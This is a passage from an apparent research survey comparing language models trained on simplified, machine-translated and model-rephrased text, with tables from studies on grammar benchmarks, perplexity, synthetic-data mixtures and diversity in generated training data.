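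Other recent work still finds that a student's size matters. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) reports that training on reasoning steps becomes reliably worth the computation it requires at about 7 billion parameters. *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026) argues that large reasoning models write solutions unsuited to small students because their training rewards solving problems, not teaching. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), students received the beginning of a teacher's solution and had to finish it. A student with 0.6 billion parameters succeeded 71% of the time, and one with 4 billion succeeded 92% of the time. On the solutions hardest to continue, the rates were 48% and 85%.

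## Small language models trained on simplified or translated text

A language model learns to produce all of its training text, whereas a translation system can be trained with machine text only on the source side, as input. The most direct way to test whether simpler text harms a language model is to train two models from scratch on two versions of the same corpus, one simpler than the other. Researchers have done this mainly with small models because each comparison requires new training runs.

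### The same web pages in simpler English

In *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining*, Velasco and Roque (2025) had the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 rewrite 2 billion tokens of educational web text for school students. The model rewrote one paragraph at a time because it tended to summarise longer documents instead of simplifying them. Velasco and Roque removed both versions of headings, long tables and any paragraph whose length changed by more than half, which left 26 million pairs of paragraphs. In one pair, "his bark is worse than his bite, he is bad-tempered but harmless" became "This person is grumpy, but he won't hurt you."

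| | Original | Simplified |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 2.00 billion | 1.71 billion |
| Words | 1.57 billion | 1.44 billion |
| Different words | 5.23 million | 2.76 million |
| Type-token ratio | 0.33% | 0.19% |
| Entropy of word frequencies | 10.58 bits | 9.87 bits |

The simplified text was less complex, with shorter sentences and shallower parse trees. It was also much less diverse, with 47% fewer distinct words. Its smaller size explains little of this, since by Heaps's law a corpus with 8% fewer words in total should have only about 4% fewer distinct words. Its entropy was equivalent to a choice among about 940 equally likely words, compared with about 1,530 for the original. However, many of the 5.23 million distinct "words" must be names, numbers and misspellings, so part of the loss may be harmless.

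Velasco and Roque trained a model on each version at six sizes, from 28 million to 500 million parameters. They then fine-tuned each model on seven language-understanding tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. They also tested the models without fine-tuning, by checking which of several options each model found most probable. These tests included:

- **BLiMP**, which pairs a grammatical sentence with a slightly different ungrammatical one, and a supplement with more varied pairs
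- **EWoK**, which tests basic knowledge of the world
- **ARC-Easy**, a set of school science questions
- **Entity tracking**, which describes a series of changes, such as moving objects between boxes, and asks for the result

The table shows the simplified model's score minus the original model's, in percentage points.

| Parameters | Fine-tuned average | BLiMP | BLiMP supplement | EWoK | ARC-Easy | Entity tracking |
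|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 million | −0.3 | −0.9 | +1.6 | −0.1 | −1.4 | +2.6 |
| 58 million | +0.4 | +1.0 | +3.1 | +1.1 | −5.5 | −8.0 |
| 79 million | −0.1 | −0.2 | +1.1 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −8.2 |
| 124 million | +0.8 | −0.3 | +0.7 | −0.1 | +0.8 | −3.3 |
| 256 million | +0.5 | +0.2 | +1.0 | −1.1 | −3.3 | −7.1 |
| 500 million | −0.4 | +0.4 | +1.9 | −1.9 | −7.0 | +1.2 |

After fine-tuning, models pretrained on the two versions scored almost equally well. Average scores rose with model size from 67.4 to 71.2 for the original text and from 67.1 to 70.8 for the simplified text, and each version was ahead at three sizes. Velasco and Roque repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds, and judging by the spread they report for each task, the seven-task average varied by roughly 0.4 to 0.9 points between runs, about as much as the two versions differed. Models with no pretraining scored six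 to nine points lower, so on these tasks the simplified text gave nearly all the benefit of pretraining on the original.

From the tests without fine-tuning, Velasco and Roque conclude that simpler text helps with grammar, while more complex text helps with world knowledge and entity tracking. The evidence for grammar is thin. On BLiMP, each version won at three of the six sizes, and the average difference was almost zero. Only the BLiMP supplement favoured simplified text at every size, by 1.6 points on average. If the two versions were equally good and each size were a coin toss, one version would win at all six sizes in 1 of every 32 tests. Velasco and Roque used eight tests, so the chance of at least one such sweep would be about 22%.

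They also pretrained each model only once, so their results don't show how much scores vary between pretraining runs. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) gives some idea of this variation, reporting BLiMP scores up to 1.6 points apart for three training runs of a 3-billion-parameter model that differed only in random seed. None of the BLiMP differences in the table is that large.

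The entity-tracking differences are larger, but this test is much less stable. Guessing would score 20%, and the models scored between 16% and 30%. Of the models trained on the original text, the one with 500 million parameters did worse than the one with 58 million. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) describes a small model whose score swung repeatedly between 20% and 40% during training.

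The EWoK scores were also close to chance, at 53% to 57% against 50% for guessing. This test can also mislead, since *Mask and You Shall Receive* (2025) found that a model whose training had failed still did remarkably well on it. ARC-Easy gives the best evidence that models learn less knowledge from simplified text. Models trained on the original text scored higher at five of six sizes, and by 7 points at the largest, though these results also come from single pretraining runs.

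### Other tests of simple text

Vaira, Chavales and Nugues (2026), in *Different Corpora, Different Skills?*, found a similar but much stronger pattern with two unrelated corpora, the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and a mixture of speech to children, dialogue and simple Wikipedia articles. Sentences averaged 20 words in the encyclopaedia and 7.5 in the mixture. They trained ten matched pairs of models, each with two random seeds.

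Models trained on the simple mixture outscored those trained on the encyclopaedia in all 20 comparisons on BLiMP, by 6 to 11 points, and changing the seed never moved a difference by more than about 2 points. On entity tracking, the encyclopaedia models scored higher in 18 of 20 comparisons, but for one pair of models, changing the seed turned the encyclopaedia model's 13.7-point lead into a 7.4-point deficit.

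These corpora differ in subject matter, document length and kind of text as well as in complexity. Velasco and Roque kept the subject matter the same and found no overall difference on BLiMP, so short, simple sentences may not explain the mixture's advantage. But their simplified web text was still very different from conversation with a toddler, so the two results don't strictly conflict.

Simplified text can also be useful alongside the original. *Beyond Repetition* (Roque and Velasco, 2025) compared models trained twice on the original paragraphs with models trained once on the originals and once on simplified versions, mixed together. The mixture raised the average fine-tuned score from 70.9 to 71.1 for a 124-million-parameter model and from 73.9 to 75.7 for a 256-million-parameter model. The gain may come from training on two wordings of each idea rather than from simplicity, since no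 model was trained on the originals mixed with equally complex rewordings.

The order of the two versions made a large difference on entity tracking. The 124-million-parameter model scored 22.4 after two passes over the original and 36.9 after training on the original and then the simplified version. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models learn entity tracking from complex text.

*Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* (Velasco and Roque, 2025) compared language models trained on translations of original English text with models trained on translations of a simplified version. The same system translated both versions into Indonesian and Tamil, and the models had 124 million to 774 million parameters. In both languages, models trained on the unsimplified version were better at predicting text that people had originally written in that language.

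On a grammar test, they were also equal or better at every size. The largest gap was between the smallest Tamil models, which scored 66.2% and 61.3%. Velasco and Roque suspect that the cause is the loss of variety in words and structure. Extra translation errors are an unlikely explanation, because simpler sentences should be easier to translate. The disadvantage in grammar did not last after further training on natural text, when each group did better in three of the six comparisons.

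### English translated from 24 languages

Machine-translated text is another kind of less varied training text. For *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, Jenny Kunz trained models with 125 million parameters on English that Gemma 3 had translated from web pages in 24 languages, and compared them with models of the same size trained on natural English web text. Kunz trained each model on 100 MB or 1 GB of text, though five of the languages had less than 1 GB available.

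In 100 MB of text, the natural corpus had 835,517 different words, while the translated corpora had between 350,870 (from Kinyarwanda) and 611,377 (from Javanese). All the translated corpora also had fewer different two-word sequences. By sentence length, however, they were not consistently less complex. Natural sentences averaged 13.7 words, and the averages for the translated corpora ranged from 8.8 to 20.9, with 13 of the 24 above 13.7. The English translated from Kinyarwanda had both the longest average sentences and the smallest vocabulary.

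Kunz then measured perplexity on four kinds of natural English text, and no model trained on translations matched the model trained on natural text on any of them. On web text, the natural model's perplexity at 100 MB was 29.06, compared with 38.22 for translations from Swedish, the best of the 24, and 79.37 for Upper Sorbian, the worst. The table compares the natural model with the best translated model for each kind of text.

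| Test text | Natural, 100 MB | Best translated, 100 MB | Natural, 1 GB | Best translated, 1 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 29.06 | 38.22 | 15.25 | 20.96 |
| Wikibooks | 19.05 | 20.09 | 12.69 | 14.24 |
| Wikivoyage | 24.10 | 25.91 | 15.62 | 16.87 |
| Wikinews | 18.41 | 19.44 | 11.75 | 13.28 |

At 100 MB, the best translated model's perplexity was 32% higher than the natural model's on the web-page test but only 5% to 8% higher on the other three tests. Kunz points out that the web pages came from the same collection as the natural training text. This gave the natural model an advantage in subject matter and style unrelated to translation. The smaller gaps are probably a better guide to the effect of translation, though they understate the typical gap because each uses the best of 24 models for that test.

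Perplexity fell for all the models with more data, but at 1 GB the best models trained on translated text were still 37% behind on web pages and 8% to 13% behind on the rest.

The results for grammar were closer. At 100 MB, the natural model scored 67.14 on BLiMP, and three translated models scored slightly higher: Swedish (67.67), Tamil (67.54) and Northern Sámi (67.26). With only one training run per model, these leads are too small to be meaningful. Kunz's text gives the natural model's score as 66.20 rather than the 67.14 in the table, and the lower score would put eight translated models ahead.

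At 1 GB, the natural model scored highest, with 75.44, followed by the Swedish model with 74.37. That 1.07-point lead is smaller than the 1.6-point spread between runs in the 3-billion-parameter experiment. But the natural model also scored 2.8 points above the median of the 19 languages with a full gigabyte, and if natural text had no advantage, it would have only a 1 in 20 chance of beating all 19. Training on translated text therefore probably lowers scores at this scale, though it is uncertain by how much.

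### Variety, accuracy and content

Among Kunz's 24 translated corpora, the less varied ones tended to produce worse models at 100 MB. The correlation between type-token ratio and average perplexity on the three Wikimedia texts was −0.56. Translation quality was a stronger predictor. Kunz had Gemma translate a separate set of test sentences from each language, and the BLEU scores of those translations had a correlation of −0.83 with the models' perplexity. Squaring the correlations shows that lexical diversity by itself could account for about 31% of the differences in perplexity, and translation quality by itself for about 69%.

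At 1 GB, the correlation with diversity disappeared (+0.06), while the one with translation quality hardly changed (−0.81). The 1 GB comparison leaves out the five languages with too little text, but this doesn't explain the change, because the correlation with diversity remained when Kunz left out the same five at 100 MB. Diversity may matter less when a model is trained on more text.

Neither factor predicted grammar scores at 1 GB. The best predictor was how similar the source language's syntax is to English syntax (correlation +0.61). Translations from languages with similar syntax may follow English sentence patterns more closely, whatever the size of their vocabulary.

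The corpora also differed in content. Web pages in Telugu and English cover different subjects, and a 10 MB sample of the English translated from Telugu contained 45,654 mentions of people, compared with 24,694 in natural English. The Upper Sorbian corpus came from a collection of only 15 million words, which limited its range of topics even before translation. Kunz lists such differences as a limitation and doesn't claim to have isolated the effect of translation.

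Velasco and Roque's paired paragraphs avoid most of this problem, but simplification can change facts as well as wording. In their examples, the rewriting model dropped the name of the American Chemical Society from a paragraph about an award. It also added that Intel had made a computer, although the original fragment named no manufacturer. The simplified version of a passage about cities gaining the same species worldwide contains contradictory statements about whether this is happening.

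Velasco and Roque compared embeddings to check whether the simplified paragraphs kept their content, and 79% had a similarity of at least 0.8 to their originals. The contradictory passage about species scored 0.94, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the facts were preserved. Lost or garbled facts, rather than simpler language, could explain the lower ARC-Easy scores. The models trained on simplified text were also trained on 14% fewer tokens, which might have disadvantaged them slightly.

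In *Readability ≠ Learnability*, Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2025) used Llama 3.1 to write two sets of stories, one for children and one for college-educated readers, with a billion tokens in each. Both sets used the same kind of template, but the template for the second required words such as "verisimilitude" and "ephemeral". They trained models with 262,000 to 33 million parameters on one set or the other, and used a language model to judge the stories these models wrote.

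Models trained on the difficult stories wrote about as coherently as those trained on the children's stories, and they became coherent faster. Small models trained on ordinary web text did much worse. The best predictor of coherence was the number of different word sequences in the training data, which was low for both sets of stories because they came from templates. This suggests that low diversity, rather than low complexity, makes text easy for a very small model to learn. Low diversity also has a drawback, since Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick found that the models were coherent only when writing the kind of text they were trained on.

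A cleaner test of simplicity would start from the same paragraphs and have one model write two new versions, one simplified and one reworded at the original level of difficulty. Both versions would then be synthetic, and researchers could discard any pair in which the facts differ. They would also need to:

- train on equal numbers of tokens, with several random seeds for each version
- change sentence complexity and vocabulary separately, since Velasco and Roque's rewriting reduced both
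- test on text that resembles neither training set more than the other

To study translated text, researchers could translate English pages into another language and back, which would keep the subject matter the same. They could also compare translations that are equally accurate but differ in how varied their words are, which would help separate the effects of lost words from those of translation errors.

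### Adding rare constructions

An average grammar score can hide large differences between constructions. In Kunz's 100 MB experiment, the model trained on natural text scored 75% on the BLiMP sentences that test quantifiers, such as "every" and "at least", while those trained on translated text scored from 60% to 89%. Velasco and Roque didn't break their BLiMP scores down by construction. If simplification had removed nearly all examples of a few constructions, their overall scores would hardly show it.

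In *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026) directly tested how much a few examples matter. They trained a 124-million-parameter model on 100 million tokens of web text and picked the nine BLiMP constructions on which it scored below chance. For each construction, they trained a new model after replacing 1% of the corpus with synthetic text. A larger model wrote this text in many genres, from legal documents to advertisements, and included the construction in each document. The million synthetic tokens contained only about 3,000 sentences with the construction. As a control, they trained another model on a corpus with 1% synthetic text that didn't target any construction.

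Scores improved on eight of the nine constructions. The table shows the two largest gains and the one failure, with an example of the grammatical sentence a model should prefer.

| Example | Web text only | Untargeted synthetic text | Targeted synthetic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Only the guests whom the chef knew had ever complained" | 20.9% | 17.0% | 69.4% |
| "It's herself that Anna blamed" | 37.2% | 44.7% | 78.9% |
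| "The girl who met the boys hurt herself" | 49.0% | 50.4% | 46.0% |

In the first example, the ungrammatical alternative moves "only" next to "the chef". The original model preferred that version about four times out of five, so it had learned a misleading pattern. More web text doesn't reliably correct such errors. On the second construction, a model of the same size trained on 10 billion tokens scored 36.2%, and Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters scored 49.6%. The small model reached 72.3% when targeted text made up 0.01% of the corpus, or about 30 example sentences.

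These gains are too large and consistent to be chance variation. Renduchintala and Bhatia published every model's score on every construction, including the scores of models trained on examples of a different construction. On each of the eight constructions that improved, the model trained on examples of that construction beat all ten others. For the sentence about the guests, the next best score was 45.4%.

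The synthetic examples followed the same sentence templates as the test, so the models may have learned narrow patterns rather than general rules. Targeting one construction sometimes lowered scores on another. In one case, the score on sentences with "there" and a quantifier fell from 23.4% to 6.5%. Average BLiMP scores, however, generally stayed the same or rose slightly.

Renduchintala and Bhatia added rare constructions to the training data, whereas simplification and translation may remove them. If a small model can learn a construction from 30 sentences, removing a similar number could have an equally large effect, even if the corpus's average sentence length and overall vocabulary barely change.

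## Language-model text in pretraining and fine-tuning

Developers of large language models now deliberately train them on text that other models wrote, sometimes on trillions of tokens of it. This text varies in how much human content it keeps.

- **Rephrased text** starts from a whole human document, which a model rewrites in another style or format. The facts should stay the same while the wording changes.
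- **Textbook-style text** starts from a topic or an outline. The model supplies most of the facts as well as the wording.
- **Question-answer data for fine-tuning** often starts from a question that a person wrote. The model writes the whole answer.

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, give examples of the first two. One source page advertises a cooling part for old Porsches. A Wikipedia-style rewrite kept the model years and choice of finishes and turned the fragments into full sentences. A question-and-answer version garbled a fact by giving the cooling area of the original part as "100% more cooling area than the stock unit". For a textbook on a baseball team's spring training, the model wrote an outline that listed a league as one of the team's two training fields. It then had to write ten chapters from the outline alone.

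### Web text, rephrased text and textbooks

Kang and colleagues trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They took the natural text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and did not filter it for quality. Mistral 7B, a model from 2023, generated all the synthetic text for the main experiments. They measured each model's loss, which is the logarithm of its perplexity, on 15 collections of English text, including books, research papers and Wikipedia.

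For a model of fixed size, they described the loss after D tokens as

L(D) = B / D^β + E,

where B and β set how fast the loss falls and E is the level it approaches with unlimited data. They fitted the formula to runs of up to 100 billion tokens, and it predicted the loss at 200 billion to within about 0.4%. The table gives the results for models with a billion parameters.

| Training text | Compared with web text alone |
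|---|---|
| Rephrased text only | No faster |
| One third rephrased, two thirds web | Same loss 5 to 10 times faster at larger budgets |
| Two thirds rephrased, one third web | About as good as one third rephrased |
| Textbook-style text only | Clearly higher loss |
| One third textbooks, two thirds web | Better after about 20 billion tokens |
| Two thirds textbooks, one third web | Worse |

A small difference in loss can produce a large speed-up because the loss curve flattens. Suppose B is 1 with D in billions of tokens, β is 0.3, and E is 2.5 for web text and 2.4 for a mixture. Web text then reaches a loss of 2.75 after 100 billion tokens, and the mixture after 33 billion, three times as fast. With the same difference in E, the mixture reaches a loss of 2.63 seven times as fast, after 142 billion tokens rather than a trillion.

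Kang and colleagues also varied the number of parameters N at 50 billion tokens, and then fitted all the runs together with

L(N, D) = A / N^α + B / D^β + E.

Synthetic text looked less useful for larger models. Extrapolations from models of up to 3 billion parameters suggest that rephrased text alone would fall behind web text, and that the advantage of adding one third textbooks would shrink. The joint formula gave the lowest E to the mixture with one third Wikipedia-style rewrites. But it also gave textbooks alone a lower E than web text, although textbooks alone had done clearly worse in training, so E seems a poor guide to runs of realistic size.

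The team trained about 400 more models to find the best share of synthetic text. For Wikipedia-style rewrites, the best share was consistently around 30%. For questions and answers, it fell from about 50% to 30% as models and budgets grew, and for textbooks it was under 5% in the smaller runs. The 30% figure is approximate because the shares listed for this search include none between 20% and 50%.

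Comparing the mixtures with an unfiltered baseline probably overstates their benefit. Rewriting messy pages in clean prose partly serves as a quality filter, so ordinary filtering might have produced some of the same gain. The textbook results may also reflect the knowledge in a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 more than anything about textbooks themselves.

### Word coverage

If lost variety were the main problem with synthetic text, the corpus with the widest vocabulary should train the best model. To test this, Kang and colleagues counted how often each token occurs in each training corpus and in the test texts. They compared the two sets of frequencies using the same kind of distance that Zhou and colleagues used for word translations. This distance grows when a corpus lacks tokens that are common in the test texts.

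Common Crawl had the widest vocabulary coverage and the smallest distance from the test texts, while synthetic text covered slightly less. Yet mixtures with about 30% synthetic text gave a lower loss than Common Crawl alone, so neither vocabulary coverage nor similarity to the test texts can fully explain the difference.

Models still had high losses on tokens that were frequent in the test but rare in their training text. Every corpus had such gaps, some of them in foreign words such as the Danish *hvor* ("where"). Common Crawl had few examples of a full stop followed by a blank line, and the model trained on it did badly wherever a paragraph ended that way. Combining corpora fills some of these gaps, which may be one reason mixtures did well.

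The test covers only single tokens. Misspellings and fragments of menus add to the vocabulary of unfiltered web pages without teaching a model much, and a corpus can use many different words in very few kinds of sentence. The result is therefore evidence against vocabulary diversity as the only explanation, but it doesn't show whether variety of structure or ideas matters more.

### Rephrasing by the trillion tokens

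*Rephrasing the Web* (2024) introduced rephrasing as a pretraining method, with models of about 1.3 billion parameters. Developers have since used it at a much larger scale. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on 17 trillion tokens from a mix of 20 trillion. The project used more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, about 6.5 trillion of them rephrased web text. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia applied five rephrasing prompts to web pages of medium-high quality and obtained 2.1 trillion new tokens. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model trained several times over on synthetic text and the best web pages, with no medium-quality web text.

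*BeyondWeb* (2025) makes the strongest case for the practice. It comes from DatologyAI, which sells data curation and also prepared Arcee's data. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 180 billion tokens with the company's rephrased text, averaged 63.7% on 14 benchmarks, compared with 56.6% for the same model trained on RedPajama, a lightly curated web corpus. With the rephrased text, the model passed 56.6% after 23 billion tokens, 7.7 times as fast as with RedPajama.

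Much of that lead could come from choosing better pages, since DatologyAI rephrased a carefully selected part of a different web corpus. Nvidia's earlier rephrased corpus also starts from selected pages, so it is a fairer comparison. It scored 61.1%, 2.6 points below DatologyAI's.

DatologyAI's smaller experiments separate these factors better. The company trained billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens, usually half good web text and half something else.

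| Other half of the training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same web text again | 45.5% |
| New web text of the same quality | 46.2% |
| Model-written continuations of the web text | 46.2% |
| Summaries of the web text | 46.7% |
| Cosmopedia, a public corpus of generated textbooks, blog posts and stories | 47.1% |
| Rephrased web text of lower quality | 48.6% |
| The same good web text, rephrased | 49.2% |
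| DatologyAI's full method | 50.4% |

Adding ten billion tokens of new human text gained only 0.7 points over repeating existing text, while rephrasing the existing text gained 3.7. Simple summaries performed nearly as well as Cosmopedia, although a smaller model wrote them with a one-line prompt. DatologyAI concludes that synthetic text helps partly by packing more information into each token. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), Wikipedia-style rewrites averaged 708 tokens, while documents in the web corpus averaged 1,243.

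Rephrased text may also help because it looks more like benchmarks, which are mostly questions. DatologyAI tested a related idea by raising the share of natural conversations, forum answers and similar text from under 4% to 50%. Accuracy rose only from 43.2% to 44.1%, and almost all of that gain had appeared by the time the share reached 20%. Style alone therefore explains little of the benefit, although forum threads don't closely resemble benchmark questions.

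*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports a larger gain from text written to resemble test questions. Adding such text late in pretraining raised the score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 30.8 to 41.9, but raised the score on the broader MMLU-Pro only from 64.8 to 66.6. The questions were modelled on the training portions of public datasets, so practice with the format may account for part of the gain.

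*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) found no advantage from synthetic text when it compared real web pages with question-answer versions of the same documents. The developers continued training an 8-billion-parameter model for 10 billion tokens on each kind of text and on a mixture. The average scores were 0.440 for real text, 0.441 for synthetic text and 0.439 for the mixture. The developers chose the real text because it led to slightly better results on knowledge and mathematics.

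### Which format and how much

*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared rephrasing prompts under equal conditions. Models with 1.2 billion parameters were trained on 21 billion tokens, half from educational web pages and half from rewritten versions of such pages. Each score below is an average over twelve benchmarks, which are grouped into six categories. The scores are low because the models are small and were trained on little text.

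| Training text | Score |
|---|---|
| Educational web pages only | 11.82 |
| DCLM, a strong filtered web corpus, only | 13.77 |
| Half summaries | 13.01 |
| Half Wikipedia-style paraphrases | 13.14 |
| Half tutorials | 14.30 |
| Half lists of frequently asked questions | 14.45 |
| Half varied questions and answers | 14.58 |
| Half tables, each with a question | 14.83 |
| Half mathematical word problems with solutions | 15.31 |

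Training on plain paraphrases and summaries gives higher scores than training on the source pages, but not higher than training on DCLM. The formats that beat DCLM reorganise the content, mostly around questions or problems. These gains are much larger than chance variation. In 72 further runs with different random seeds, adding tables raised the score by 4.7 to 5.2 points, while results for the same setup typically varied by less than half a point.

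The gains are uneven, however. With word problems, the score on SQuAD, a test of finding answers in a passage, rose from 42.6 to 53.8. That one test accounts for about 0.9 of the 1.5-point lead over DCLM in average score.

Niklaus and colleagues also report weaker everyday reasoning. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a situation, training on the word-problem mixture gave a score of 7.7, compared with 9.3 for DCLM. But training on the educational web pages alone gave 7.5, so the choice of web text seems to explain the lower score better than the synthetic half does.

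Dropping the web text usually made results worse. Tutorials alone scored 12.32, two points less than the mixture, while word problems alone scored 15.20, almost the same as with web text. As the synthetic share increased from 10% to 90%, the average over four formats rose from 15.1 to a plateau of about 16.8 between 60% and 80%.

That is at least twice the best share in Kang and colleagues' experiments. The two studies used different prompts, generators and web text, but the difference probably also depends on how success was measured. Loss on books and web pages measures how well a model predicts natural prose, while benchmarks measure how well it answers questions. A developer who cares about both would likely choose a share in between.

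### Larger generators

A more capable model might be expected to write better training text, but above a fairly low threshold it often does not.

- Kang and colleagues found that rewrites by an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 were better than those by a 3-billion-parameter one. A 70-billion-parameter version did worse than the 8-billion one on Wikipedia-style rewrites and about equally well on questions and answers.
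- In DatologyAI's test, generators with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters led to scores of 47.3%, 48.8% and 49.2%.
- Niklaus and colleagues got 13.8 with a Gemma 3 generator of 270 million parameters, 15.3 with one of a billion and 14.8 with one of 27 billion.

A generator's general ability was also a poor guide to the quality of its training text. Of four generators that DatologyAI compared, the one with the lowest benchmark scores produced the best training text, though all four results were within a point of each other. Rephrasing takes its facts from the source document, so the generator needs little knowledge of its own. Textbook-style text depends much more on the generator's knowledge, and these tests do not cover it.

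### Fine-tuning on generated answers

Variety is harder to achieve in fine-tuning data, because a model writes each answer from scratch. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) started from Dolly, a set of about 15,000 questions and tasks with human-written answers. They had twelve models, four in each of three size groups, answer the same questions.

They measured lexical diversity as 100 minus a BLEU score that compares each answer with all the others. Human answers scored 89.15 and synthetic ones 79.60. The synthetic score doesn't fit the averages they report for the three size groups, which run from 80.3 to 82.3, so the true gap may be nearer seven to nine points. The models' answers were three times as long as the human ones, which gives them more chances to overlap. But length can't explain why the models' vocabulary also grew much more slowly with the number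 of words.

Human and model answers were almost equally varied in meaning. The average distance between the embeddings of two answers was 0.971 for people and 0.951 for models. Since most pairs of answers respond to different questions, this measure mainly reflects the range of questions, which was the same for both.

Schaffelder and Gatt then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on answers written by one model, by four models of similar size, or by people. The table shows how predictable each tuned model's answers were to the original Llama. Ranges cover generators of different sizes.

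| Fine-tuning data | Perplexity of answers, 8B | Perplexity of answers, 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| Answers from one model | 1.26 | 1.15–1.27 |
| Answers from four models | 1.38 | 1.26–1.42 |
| Human answers | 2.68 | 2.41 |

Tuning on several sources kept the output slightly broader than tuning on one, but much narrower than tuning on human answers. Tuning on several sources also made both models better at predicting unseen human answers. After tuning on one source, the smaller model predicted these answers less well than after tuning on several, and the larger model predicted them about as well as before tuning.

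However, the single source was always a Llama model, and the 8-billion-parameter model was trained on its own answers, which changes a model little. The Llama models also wrote less varied answers than the others. Training on answers written entirely by Qwen or Gemma would show whether the number of sources matters or only their difference from the model being trained. Schaffelder and Gatt acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of diversity from other effects of mixing sources.

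Besides variety, the kind of fine-tuning data affected self-preference and safety. The original 8-billion-parameter model strongly preferred its own summaries of news articles to other authors' summaries. Its bias score fell from 0.26 to 0.19 after fine-tuning on data from one source, to 0.16 after data from several sources and to about zero after human data. But the model tuned on human data chose every author's summaries about half the time, so its choices may no longer have reflected quality at all. Fine-tuning on any of these kinds of data could weaken safeguards against harmful requests. Models tuned on synthetic answers tended to give better-written harmful answers than models tuned on human answers.

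### A narrow vocabulary of insults

Lost words should matter directly in detoxification, the task of rewriting an insulting sentence politely without changing its meaning. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, took polite sentences from a human dataset and had Llama 3, Qwen3 and Cogito models make them toxic. They then trained a small model to turn the toxic versions back into the polite ones, the same arrangement as in back-translation.

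The human data contained 390 different insults, and the ten synthetic sets contained between 293 and 386. The synthetic insults were also less evenly spread. One Qwen model used its most common swear word 15,413 times, while the most common one in the human data occurred 6,080 times.

| Training data | Different insults | Insults left in test output | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 390 | 34 | 0.481 |
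| Synthetic, from the polite sentences | 293–367 | 36–45 | 0.428–0.459 |
| Synthetic, from negative reviews | 326–386 | 40–49 | 0.322–0.362 |

The combined score covers politeness, preserved meaning and fluency. Human data did best on every measure in the table, which Pletenev and colleagues attribute to the narrow vocabulary of the synthetic datasets.

Comparing the synthetic sets weakens that explanation. The model trained on the set with only 293 insults left 37 in its output, while one trained on a set with 342 left 45. The sets made from reviews generally had more insults than those made from polite sentences, but the models trained on them had much lower combined scores, mainly because they changed the meaning more. The test sentences also came from the same dataset as the human training data, which gave that data an advantage in subject and style. Models trained on data with a narrow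 vocabulary did worse, but the experiment doesn't show that the vocabulary caused most of the loss.

### Adding variety

The simplest way to vary synthetic text is to change the prompt each time. To generate documents with rare grammatical constructions, Renduchintala and Bhatia drew a genre at random for each document, along with words from a list of the 10,000 most frequent. *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?* (2026) had several models write search queries for online shops under different instructions. Instructions about sentence form clearly increased the variety of word pairs, while the other kinds left it almost the same as a plain prompt. The effect of the form instructions varied by model, with much more varied queries from Gemini 3.1 and Opus 4.6 but more repetitive ones from Qwen3.

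Another method is to start from more human material. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) generated sets of school mathematics problems, using between 0.1% and 10% of an existing collection as seeds, then fine-tuned a small Llama model on each set. Models trained on more diverse sets scored better. However, more seeds also bring more kinds of problem, so the gain may come from content rather than wording. Varied seeds and prompts also do not guarantee good training text. Kang and colleagues generated textbooks for four different audiences on topics drawn from web pages, but the textbooks were still worse training data than web text.

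DatologyAI reports that the gains from text rephrased in a single style level off, while those from its own mixture of formats and styles continue. But Cosmopedia, one of the corpora whose gains levelled off, has only about 27 billion tokens. The longest run used 400 billion tokens of synthetic text, so the model saw Cosmopedia about 15 times. Repetition could explain that plateau just as well as uniform style.

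The choice of generator also changes how repetitive the text is. When Niklaus and colleagues had small models write 10,000 math word problems each, 7,619 of Qwen 3's began with "Problem:", and its full set had only 40 different openings, compared with 1,897 in SmolLM2's. SmolLM2 made more mistakes. Only 57% of its equations were correct, compared with 79% of Qwen's, and 23% of its problems contained no numbers. Models trained on SmolLM2's text still scored higher across four formats, averaging 16.6 compared with 14.5 for those trained on Qwen's. Niklaus and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than following the format.

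The other four generators fit this conclusion less well. Falcon 3 had the second-fewest openings, 476, but the second-best score. Gemma 3 had almost as many openings as SmolLM2 but the second-worst score. SmolLM2's developers had also trained it specifically to rewrite text, which could explain its success even if variety had no effect.

Developers can also alter the generator's internal activations. *Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026) added fixed vectors to them while the model wrote in languages with little data. In most setups the text became more varied, and models trained on it generally did better, though more variety did not always bring better results. *On the Diversity of Synthetic Data* (2024) also found a positive correlation between the variety of synthetic training data and performance in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, especially after fine-tuning.

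Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, select for variety directly. Their data teaches models to call software functions, such as one that looks up a share price. The generator proposes several requests at a time, a filter removes unrealistic ones, and the program keeps those that add most to the collection. If D measures the diversity of a set E, a candidate c scores

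D(E ∪ {c}) − D(E).

Suppose D counts distinct words and E contains only "How much is Apple stock worth?" The candidate "How much is Intel stock worth?" scores 1 because it adds one new word, while "Did Amazon's price change last month?" scores 6. The real system combines several measures of wording, structure and meaning. It also varies the values in the requests, because models otherwise keep choosing famous companies.

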